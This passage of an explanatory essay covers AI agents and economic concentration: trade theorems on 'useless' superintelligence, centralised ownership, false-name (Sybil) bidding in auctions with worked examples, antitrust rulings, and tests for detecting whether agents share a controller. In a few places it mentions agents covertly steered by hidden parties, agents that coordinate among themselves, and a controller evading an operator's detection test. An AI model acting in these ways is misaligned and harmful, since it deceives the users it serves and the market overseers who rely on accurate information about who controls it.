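Two of the theorems that Cai and colleagues prove suggest that a powerful agent and everyone else may stop dealing with each other. This differs from the usual idea of concentration, in which a powerful agent takes over its customers' trade.

In Theorem 2, which has three agents, Agent 1 gains more from a dollar spent on itself than from a dollar spent on either of the others. If it were buying from them, it could gain more per dollar and keep the money by buying from itself instead, so in equilibrium it buys only from itself. Any dollar the other two spend on Agent 1 therefore never returns to them. They buy nothing from it and, as in the two-agent game, either trade with each other or don't trade at all.

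Theorem 6 covers an economy of two "more powerful" AI agents and two "less capable" humans. Every buyer, human or AI, gains more from a dollar spent on either AI than from one spent on either human. For the same reason as before, the AIs never buy from the humans, so the humans never buy from the AIs. The economy splits into one of AIs and one of humans, and the AIs contribute nothing to the humans, however capable they are. The paper's title, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, refers to this result.

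For example, suppose each human gains 100 per dollar from an AI, 3 from the other human and 1 from themselves. Each AI gains 10 per dollar from itself, 25 from the other AI and 5 from a human. If the humans care only about the long run, they trade with each other for 3 per dollar and turn down the 100 they could get from an AI. The theorems' conditions are stricter than necessary. By the doubling rule, an AI that gains 10 from itself would also refuse to buy from a human who offered 19.

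In this equilibrium, the AIs don't end up with anyone's money, because the humans don't buy from them. This requires the humans to be very patient. With these numbers, a human with a discount factor below about 0.985 would rather buy from an AI once and lose the dollar. The AIs would then collect all the money, even if no two of them had the same controller.

### Owners who spend

The obvious objection to the theorems is that AI systems don't buy things for themselves. Their owners spend the income on food, houses and holidays, and the companies that run the systems pay staff and suppliers, so some of the money should return to the rest of the economy.

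Human ownership of an AI isn't enough alone to restore trade with outsiders. Suppose the owner and the AI act as one player. Let s be what the owner gains from a dollar spent inside the group, on the AI's services, and c what the owner gains from a dollar spent on outsiders. This is the same problem the group faces in the money model, so the owner buys from outsiders only if c is at least 2s. If the AI's services are worth 10 per dollar to the owner, outsiders have to offer something worth at least 20. As the AI gets better at serving its owner, s rises and outsiders have to offer more.

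But the model assumes that the owner always gains from spending more on the AI. Suppose instead that the owner gains 10 per dollar from the AI only until it has spent 40% of all the money in the economy on those services in an episode. Outsiders offer only 5 per dollar and spend everything they earn on the AI. If the owner kept all the money inside, it would get 4. If it instead spends 40% inside and 30% on outsiders, who hold the remaining 30% and spend it on the AI in the same episode, it gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Trade continues even though the outsiders' product is worth half as much as the AI's, provided that the outsiders gain at least three and a third times as much from the AI as from themselves.

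The model also assumes the AI has unlimited capacity, since a dollar it spends on itself always buys the same amount. Real machines have limited time, so doing more of one task means doing less of another. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can produce one report or 10 meals. The AI is better at both. If they exchange 10 reports for 10 meals, the AI spends six minutes writing reports instead of half an hour cooking, and the person gets 10 reports for an hour's work instead of one. This argument from comparative advantage applies however capable the AI is.

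Trade does not guarantee the person a good living. If an hour of the person's cooking saves half an hour of machine time, and machine time costs two cents an hour, nobody will pay more than one cent for the meals cooked in that hour. The claim that a superintelligence would be useless to others rests on assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly. Relaxing them restores trade but not equal bargaining power.

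### Does AI favour central control?

The money model takes the groups as given. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how large such groups are likely to become. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. They argue that AI weakens this obstacle and a second one, the limit on how much information one person can process.

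In their model, a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafes in a chain, each put effort into the business before they know how they will divide the proceeds. Whoever owns a cafe has something to fall back on if negotiations fail, and so has more reason to put in effort. Suppose that running the cafes together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by r, and that a manager working alone can obtain a fraction z of the value that the same effort has when working with headquarters. Central ownership then produces more in total if

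r > 1 + 3z

If a manager alone can get half the value, the condition requires joint direction to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when the condition isn't met.

Local ownership is better, however, if a manager's local knowledge can't be transferred. The cafe is worthless without that knowledge, so headquarters gains no advantage from owning the cafe, and taking ownership away from the manager weakens the manager's incentives. Once AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, the earlier argument for ownership by headquarters applies again.

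Processing capacity enters when there are N managers and headquarters can handle only K of their businesses at once. With identical managers, the sufficient condition is

r > (N/K) × [1 + z(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For a chain of 100 cafes with z = 0.1, r must be above 11 if headquarters can handle ten cafes, but only above 1.1 if it can handle all 100. A technology that raises K may therefore move a whole industry towards central ownership without making coordination more valuable.

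The model favours headquarters by assuming that the managers can't work with each other unless headquarters takes part. AI agents that exchange information easily might manage without it, as the cold-air market did with only an auctioneer at its centre. The model also assumes that the parties choose the ownership arrangement that produces the most in total, but a controller that wanted power might centralise even where this was wasteful.

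As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields, whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow.

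Most of this happened before AI agents existed, so it supports the general link between computing and firm size better than it supports any forecast about AI. National figures can also be misleading. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that attributes most of the rise in retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new places. A chain that opens in another town raises national concentration but may give local shoppers one more shop.

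Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against concentration. AI systems still do badly in rare situations with little data, some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back, and no contract covers every contingency, even between machines. Laws and customers may also require human judgement in a courtroom or a cockpit. They expect the technical limits to matter for a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though they allow that local decisions may have the advantage in turbulent times.

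Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more doubtful about central planning. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they argue that collecting and acting on everyone's preferences can easily exceed the capacity of any single coordination point. They also cite a 2025 result on traffic control, in which a planner that directs most of the vehicles cannot find a strategy that is both worthwhile for every participant and able to withstand competition. In that problem, the best outcome for society requires decentralised competition. More processing power would not remove this limit, but the result comes from one traffic model and may not carry over to other markets.

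### Equal budgets, unequal agents

Wealth may also concentrate without joint control if some people have better agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Because agents can negotiate far more often than people, small advantages could accumulate quickly.

Their proposed remedy draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair, in Dworkin's sense, if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Because the currency is allotted to users rather than agents, a person with a thousand agents gets no more than a person with one.

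Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the bidding equal. A better agent may bid more cleverly or do more with what it buys, and people without agents are left out. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, everyone had the same budget, but sellers represented by the stronger model had an advantage of more than a fifth of the median price. An advantage of that size on every transaction would matter much more if agents handled most of a household's spending.

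### One conglomerate, many shareholders

The most extreme prediction is that a single conglomerate may eventually own everything worth owning. It comes from *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The post describes a scenario in which everyone with money tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. The agents that do best early on reinvest their profits in the next best opportunities, buying or merging with the companies already there. Human companies become sluggish as they grow, but an AI can copy itself to handle each new business.

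The argument depends on a lasting difference in returns. If two funds start equal and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%, the first has 71% of their combined money after 50 years and 86% after 100. If both earn 10%, their shares never change. Since everyone in the post has the same AI, the difference has to come from early luck or from markets that nobody else can enter, such as advanced chip manufacturing. Mergers may also be harder to arrange than the post suggests, because a firm can often gain more by staying out while its rivals merge.

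Even a single conglomerate would not necessarily concentrate wealth. If two equal funds merge and every investor receives shares in the new one, one controller replaces two, but each investor owns as much as before. In the post's forecast, some shareholders would have enormous holdings and others almost none.

A reply to the post argues that such a division would not be stable. Large owners could influence the law, charge monopoly prices for something the others need or, in the end, use force. People with few shares might therefore lose them, even if the shares were valuable on paper. In a milder version of this argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively, and that firms whose AI systems search, summarise and select information also influence public debate. They add that democratic participation may suffer if people see less reason to educate themselves,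 though they regard that as an open question.

### Would personal AI representatives help?

One response is to give every person an AI to represent their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, another forum post, supports the idea but gives reasons it might not be enough. Gradual disempowerment is the fear that people will lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work others needed them for. Companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford to run them on more computing power. Today a citizen can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains, but a citizen's cheap AI model might not outwit a company's expensive one.

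The post also argues that even if all the models were equally capable, a company's agents would work towards one goal and share what they know, while citizens' agents would have different goals. Suppose 1,000 citizens with one agent each face a company that runs 1,000 agents. The company can withdraw all of its agents at once, whereas a single citizen's refusal is barely noticeable, like that of one member among ten in the money model. The post concludes that people also need institutions, something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

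Commenters disagree about how serious this is. One replies that personal agents whose users have similar values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, which would reduce the company's advantage. The results on teams support this for agents with exactly the same goal, but citizens' interests overlap only partly. Another commenter proposes that the government run an equally powerful representative for each person, and that these representatives debate in a parliament under fixed rules. That would resolve the inequality between citizens, but whoever ran the system would have a new kind of power over all of them.

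### Entry, rivals and merger law

Newcomers can undo concentration if entry costs are low. Suppose ten agents sell in the quantity market and each must earn at least 1.1 per period to cover its fixed costs. Each earns 1.19, and an eleventh would earn only 1. If one controller takes over six of them, five decision-makers remain and each earns 4. All five sell the same amount, so the HHI by controller is 2,000, rather than the 4,000 it would be if the six agents kept their combined 60% share. The higher profits attract five new sellers, after which each decision-maker again earns 1.19 and the HHI returns to 1,000. The six agents' combined earnings have fallen from 7.1 before the takeover to 1.19.

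If fixed costs for newcomers had risen above 2.9, nobody would have entered and the index would have stayed at 2,000. The effect on concentration therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes entry cheaper or more expensive, and it can do both. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that one person will be able to build a billion-dollar company, which would mean many more potential entrants. The evidence for this is thin so far. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a language model made every key decision for a small online shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. Chip factories, on the other hand, remain extremely expensive to build. A firm can also keep rivals out if it can calculate exactly how much it can charge without making entry worthwhile for them.

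Rival models can also make it harder for separate firms to act as one. The broken price agreements in the vending simulation suggest this, though better models may learn to keep such agreements.

Competition law is the remaining obstacle, and American authorities still use it to stop mergers between local competitors. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes how Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million in 2025, agreed to join a larger local competitor. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation and pressed the hospital to look for other buyers. The parties abandoned the deal, and in September 2026 a hospital system with no hospital in the area announced that it would buy Fairfield instead.

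The Commission could step in because there was a transaction to investigate. A controller that expands by running more copies of its own agents can go from controlling one agent in ten to six in ten without a merger or acquisition for the authorities to review.

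## How can a market tell one controller from many traders?

When a controller expands by copying its agents, other traders may not notice, because each copy can have its own account and most market rules apply to accounts, not to whoever controls them. A controller can exploit this by posing as several independent traders, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In an auction, the bids it makes under invented names are called false-name bids.

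In the quantity market, a controller gained from splitting a firm only if rivals believed the parts were independent. A controller that uses false names can gain while still directing all of its agents, because the market's rules treat them as separate traders.

### Two names can be cheaper than one

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a well-known way to auction several different goods. Bidders state what each good and each combination is worth to them. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other bidders. If each bidder uses only one name, no bidder can do better than bidding honestly, because a winner's payment depends only on the other bidders' bids.

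Suppose a rival bids 10 for two goods together and nothing for either one alone, while a controller values the pair at 12. If the controller bids under one name, it wins both goods and pays 10, the amount the rival would otherwise have gained. The controller therefore gains 2.

Suppose the controller instead enters as two bidders, B1 and B2, which each bid 9 for a different good. Together they beat the rival. Without B1, the rival would win and the other bidders would get a total value of 10. With B1 present, they get 9, all of which goes to B2, so B1 pays the difference of 1. B2 pays 1 for the same reason. The controller pays 2 for the pair instead of 10, and the seller receives 8 less.

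The rival misses out on 10 in both cases. But the auction credits B1 and B2 each with the 9 that the other gains, as if that gain went to a stranger.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example where a bidder pays less by using two names, without exaggerating its values. The bidder values each of two goods at 7. It pays 12 for both under one name, but 10 if it splits its honest bid between two names.

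Bidding under false names can also win goods for a controller who values them less than a rival does. If the controller valued the pair at only 5, an honest bid would lose to the rival, who values the pair at twice that. Two false-name bids of 9 would still win both goods for a total of 2.

But exaggerating is risky. If two more bidders each offered 8 for one of the goods, B1 and B2 would still win but would pay 8 each, or 16 for a pair worth 12. An honest bid of 12 would have lost and cost nothing. The controller therefore needs a fair idea of what others will bid.

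### Why a better auction rule doesn't solve the problem

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of several goods can both always give the goods to the bidders who value them most and make a single honest bid every bidder's best choice. Their argument works with the numbers above.

Suppose two separate bidders each value a different good at 9, and a rival offers 10 for the pair. The separate bidders should win. They should still win if one of them valued its good at only slightly more than 1, because their total would still exceed 10. In that case the auction could not charge that bidder more than about 1, or the bidder would refuse to take part. So the auction can't charge much more than 1 when the bidder's value is 9 either, because the bidder could claim the lower value.

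If one controller that values each good at 9 and the pair at 18 replaces the two bidders, it could pose as two people and pay about 2. The auction removes the incentive to do so only if the controller would pay no more than about 2 when bidding under one name.

Finally, suppose a controller values each good at 4 and the pair at 8. The rival values the pair at 10, so it should win. But closing the loophole for false names lets this controller claim that the pair is worth 18 to it, win both goods for about 2 and gain about 6.

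The difficulty arises because the rival wants both goods or neither. B1 adds nothing to the highest possible total of 10 when only the rival is present, but raises it from 10 to 18 when B2 is there too. Yokoo and colleagues show that the VCG mechanism resists false names if the amount a bidder adds to the total never rises when other bidders join. This holds, for example, when the goods are identical and no bidder values an additional unit more than the one before. If the rival valued the two goods at 5 each, whether or not it got both, the controller would pay 10 whether it used one name or two.

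False names are therefore mainly a problem where goods are worth more together, such as computing time and storage for the same job.

### What it costs to resist false names

An auctioneer can choose a rule that makes false names useless and accept that the goods won't always go to the bidders who value them most. In *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) show that, under assumptions they describe as apparently minor, no such rule can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible total value when there are m goods. That is two-thirds for two goods and about 18% for ten. The rules known at the time generally guaranteed only 1/m of that value, or none of it.

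The alternative is to keep the VCG mechanism and tolerate some false names. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) shows that the resulting loss of value can be bounded. Let α be the largest factor by which having other goods can raise a good's value to a bidder. If one bidder uses false names, any equilibrium still achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the highest possible total value. The same bound holds with several such bidders if nobody risks a loss and the bids respect the same limit α.

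If the rival valued one good at 4 and the pair at 10, the second good would add 6, so α would be 1.5 and the guarantee 40%. With ten goods and the same α, the guarantee would still be 40%, more than twice the best possible under a rule that resists false names. But there is no guarantee against a rival that gets nothing from a single good, like the one in the main example. B1 and B2 could bid 10 each and win the pair for free, even if the pair were almost worthless to their controller. The guarantee covers only the total value of the allocation, so the seller may still lose most of its revenue.

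An auctioneer with a single good to allocate can resist false names without wasting anything, but only by giving up other aims. If a university gives away an hour on its computers by lottery among ten applicants, an applicant who enters ten times under different names raises their chance of winning from 10% to 53%.

Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) ask in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* whether any cleverer lottery would resist false names. They consider only rules that always give the good to someone, treat all names alike, never charge a bidder who bids zero, and make honest bidding always best. The only such rule that also resists false names is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

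Part of the proof concerns one high bidder facing n − 1 equal low bidders. If a rule leaves the high bidder with some fixed chance of losing, the bidder can recover roughly 1/n of that chance by submitting a false low bid. To deter every such bid, the rule must make the high bidder's payoff fall by at least a matching amount each time another low bidder joins. These drops would add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, so the payoff would have to start out infinite. The rule must therefore leave a high bidder almost no chance of losing when there are many low bidders.

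This makes it hard to spread access to scarce goods without checking identities. Pan and colleagues mention event tickets, which organisers sometimes price low so that fans with small budgets have a chance of getting one. Resellers then use false names to get round the limit on tickets per buyer.

One of their examples avoids the problem by wasting most of the good. It halves the total amount allocated with every registered name, so two bidders share a quarter of it and ten share about a thousandth. A more practical approach is to require only that using false names doesn't benefit a bidder on average when everyone else is honest. This allows lotteries among bidders who value the good above a certain amount.

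### Splitting up in a barter network

The gain from false names also has a limit in some markets without an auctioneer. *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which users swap a resource directly with their neighbours. Each user divides its supply among its neighbours in proportion to what each gave it in the previous round. The journal version, *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* (2024), gives the file-sharing network BitTorrent as the main example.

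A user can pose as several users and divide its supply and its neighbours among them. Cheng and colleagues prove that this can at most double what the user receives, and that no smaller limit holds for every network.

An example shows how a user can nearly double what it receives. B has 1 unit to share and two neighbours, P with 10 units and Q with 90. P has no other neighbour, while Q can also trade with R, which has 9 units. Under one name, B ends up sending everything to P and receives P's 10 units, while Q and R trade with each other.

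Now B splits into two false users, B1 and B2. B1 offers P only 0.01 of a unit, and B2 offers Q the remaining 0.99. P still sends all 10 units, because it has nobody else to trade with. Q divides its 90 units between B2 and R in proportion to what they send, so B2 receives about 8.9. The two false users get 18.9 units in total, compared with 10 before. B could not do this under one name, because a user that receives more from P than from Q must also send more to P.

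The limit of two depends on a model in which false users can't trade with each other and splitting gives them nothing more to share. The result gives no limit on what the group can gain in the money model, where B1 and B2 could buy from each other and keep all the money they received.

### Why a large market may not help

Manipulation may matter less in larger markets because each trader has less influence on prices. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, examines this effect in a method of exchanging bundles of goods at calculated prices, without real money. The most a trader with a single name can gain by misreporting preferences is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of names, so it is about a tenth as large in a market with a hundred times as many names.

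Nag shows that this protection extends to controllers only if every controller's share of the names shrinks towards zero as the market grows. A controller that keeps 10% of the names can still move prices and profit from it, however large the market becomes. A market operator that counts accounts may therefore wrongly think its market is safe, just as an HHI calculated by agent can hide a concentrated market.

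The method's fairness has the same weakness. It limits envy between individual names, but a controller with one name may still have good reason to envy a controller with fifty.

Charging a fee for each name can deter false names, and Nag calculates how high the fee must be in a large market. In the two-good auction, the second name is worth 8 to the controller, so a fee above 8 would deter the controller from using it. But the same fee would also keep out every honest bidder who expects to gain less than the fee.

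A market can avoid this by checking identities. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta cite a proposal to check the identities of only some participants, which can be enough to make using false names unprofitable for everyone.

### What the law counts as one actor

Identity checks help only if the market knows which traders to count as one. Competition law faces the same question, and in the United States the answer has changed. In *Copperweld*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted its 1951 ruling that two subsidiaries of the same liquor company conspired illegally by jointly refusing to supply a wholesaler. In that earlier ruling, the Court called common ownership a particularly poor defence when firms "hold themselves out as competitors". This description fits quite well when one controller's agents pose as rivals.

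*Copperweld* ended that approach for wholly owned subsidiaries because the majority thought it gave too much weight to whether a company had incorporated part of its business separately. Under the ruling, agents of one company that pretend to compete are not making an illegal agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, though they may still be breaking an auction's rules or committing fraud.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) dealt with the opposite case, in which separate owners acted through one body. The league's 32 teams had formed a company to license their names and logos. In 2000 they let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year licence for headwear. American Needle, which had made caps under its own licence, sued. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission described the issue in their brief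 as whether the league, the teams and their licensing company had functioned as a single entity.

The Court decided unanimously that they had not. The test is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". The teams all want the league to succeed, but they have different owners, compete for fans and players, and could each sell their own logo. The teams acted through the joint company, so its licensing decisions counted as agreements between them. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to judge the effect on competition, without ruling on whether the licence was illegal.

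The table applies these two rulings to AI agents. The Court has not considered such cases, so the last column is only a likely reading.

| Arrangement | Players in an economic model | Agreement under Section 1? |
|---|---|---|
| A company directs its own agents | One | No |
| Owners agree that their agents will count each other's profits | Several, with λ above 0 | Yes |
| Each owner independently chooses an agent that does so | Several, with λ above 0 | Probably not |
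| Owners knowingly let one provider set all their prices | One | Probably |
| A provider steers its clients' agents without telling them | One | Unclear, since the clients agreed to nothing |

When economists model a market, they count the decision-makers, but legal results also depend on whose interests are involved and whether anyone agreed to anything. The cases in the first, fourth and fifth rows can therefore lead to the same prices but different legal results.

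European law reaches a similar result by treating a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as a single economic unit. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), the pen maker Parker had told its wholly owned subsidiaries where they could sell. The European Court of Justice held that the ban on agreements between firms did not apply, because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide for themselves. The court also applied the single-unit idea to liability in *Akzo Nobel* (2009), confirming that when a wholly owned subsidiary joins a cartel with outsiders, the authorities may presume that the parent exercised decisive influence over it and hold the parent liable.

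If coordination within one enterprise is not an agreement, merger law and monopolisation law have to deal with any harm it causes. But a single firm breaks monopolisation law only if it has or threatens to gain a monopoly. A controller that gains 30% of a market by copying its own agents escapes merger review, and its share would normally be too small for a monopolisation case.

### New rules on pricing software

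Recent American rules on pricing software deal mainly with competitors that rely on the same supplier. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, claiming that the software used landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor.

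California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to all industries and covers pricing methods that two or more persons use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits pressuring others to adopt the prices the method recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

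New York passed a narrower law in October 2025 that covers only rented homes. It forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords, if they know or recklessly ignore that the software does this. RealPage challenged the law in court the following month.

These rules focus on data from competitors, which a common supplier doesn't always need. In Harrington's model, the developer gained from making prices respond more strongly to demand. An algorithm could do this without data from competitors, and it would then probably fall outside all three sets of rules.

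None of these rules requires a seller to reveal who controls its agents. The monitor in the RealPage case can find out how the software works, but not whether two landlords are controlled by the same person. If one company owned all the flats in a city, the rules would not stop it from setting all the rents together.

### Knowing who is behind an agent

Proposals on AI agents more often focus on whether an agent is loyal to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", parties such as developers, platforms or advertisers that influence an agent without the user's knowledge. Pinter's controller is an extreme case. Stocker and Lehr add that when agents bargain with each other, it may be unclear whom each one represents. They call for ways to measure whether agents serve their users and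 what kind of deals the agents make.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants AI agents that do the work of a lawyer or an estate agent to owe their users the same legal duties as those professionals. It also wants audits and more transparency. These proposals appear in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, its summary of a report by Sally Hubbard.

Auditing agents for loyalty to their users could expose a provider that steers its clients' agents, but not a user who runs a hundred agents under different names, because all hundred may be loyal to that user. To detect this, other traders or the market operator would need information about the user. The table compares what they could ask for.

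| Information about each agent | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|
| Proof that a real person or company holds the account | A controller that uses friends, employees or shell companies |
| The model it runs on | Whether copies of that model have the same controller |
| Its legal owner | A parent company, or a provider that steers agents for many owners |
| The company or person that ultimately owns it | A provider that steers agents for many owners |
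| Everyone who can change its instructions or stop it | Agreements between controllers, and agents that coordinate by themselves |

The last row comes closest to the definition of a controller. It also fits *Copperweld*, where the majority relied on the parent's power to take control. The answer may include more than one name, because both the owner and the provider of a rented agent can often change what it does. An operator could keep the list confidential so that rivals don't learn who is trading.

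The operator would still have to verify the answers. It could compare them with payment records and logs of who changed an agent's instructions, but a controller determined to hide may give instructions through other people.

### Testing how agents respond

A market operator could also look for joint control in the agents' behaviour. Separate agents may charge similar prices too, so a useful test changes something that matters to a common controller but not to a separate agent.

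In the earlier market, A, B1 and B2 choose prices, and each agent's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus half the sum of the other two prices. Suppose the operator charges B1 a fee of 0.8 for every unit it sells, while the prices of A and B1 stay the same. If B2 is a separate trader, it has no reason to react, because neither its costs nor the demand for its product has changed. If one controller runs both B1 and B2, it would cut B2's price by 0.10, because it now earns less on each sale by B1 and so loses less when B2 attracts B1's customers.

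If B2 decides for itself but gives weight λ to B1's profit, it cuts its price by 0.10 × λ. The test therefore measures that weight, but it cannot show whether the weight comes from a common controller, a shared utility function or an agreement.

In a real market, B1 would probably change its price as soon as it had to pay the fee, and B2 might react to that change. The operator would have to keep B1's price fixed for a while, or run the test in a copy of the market, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* did with forced price changes.

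A controller that recognised the test could leave B2's price unchanged. In this example, that would cost it only 0.02 per period, out of a combined profit of about 66.
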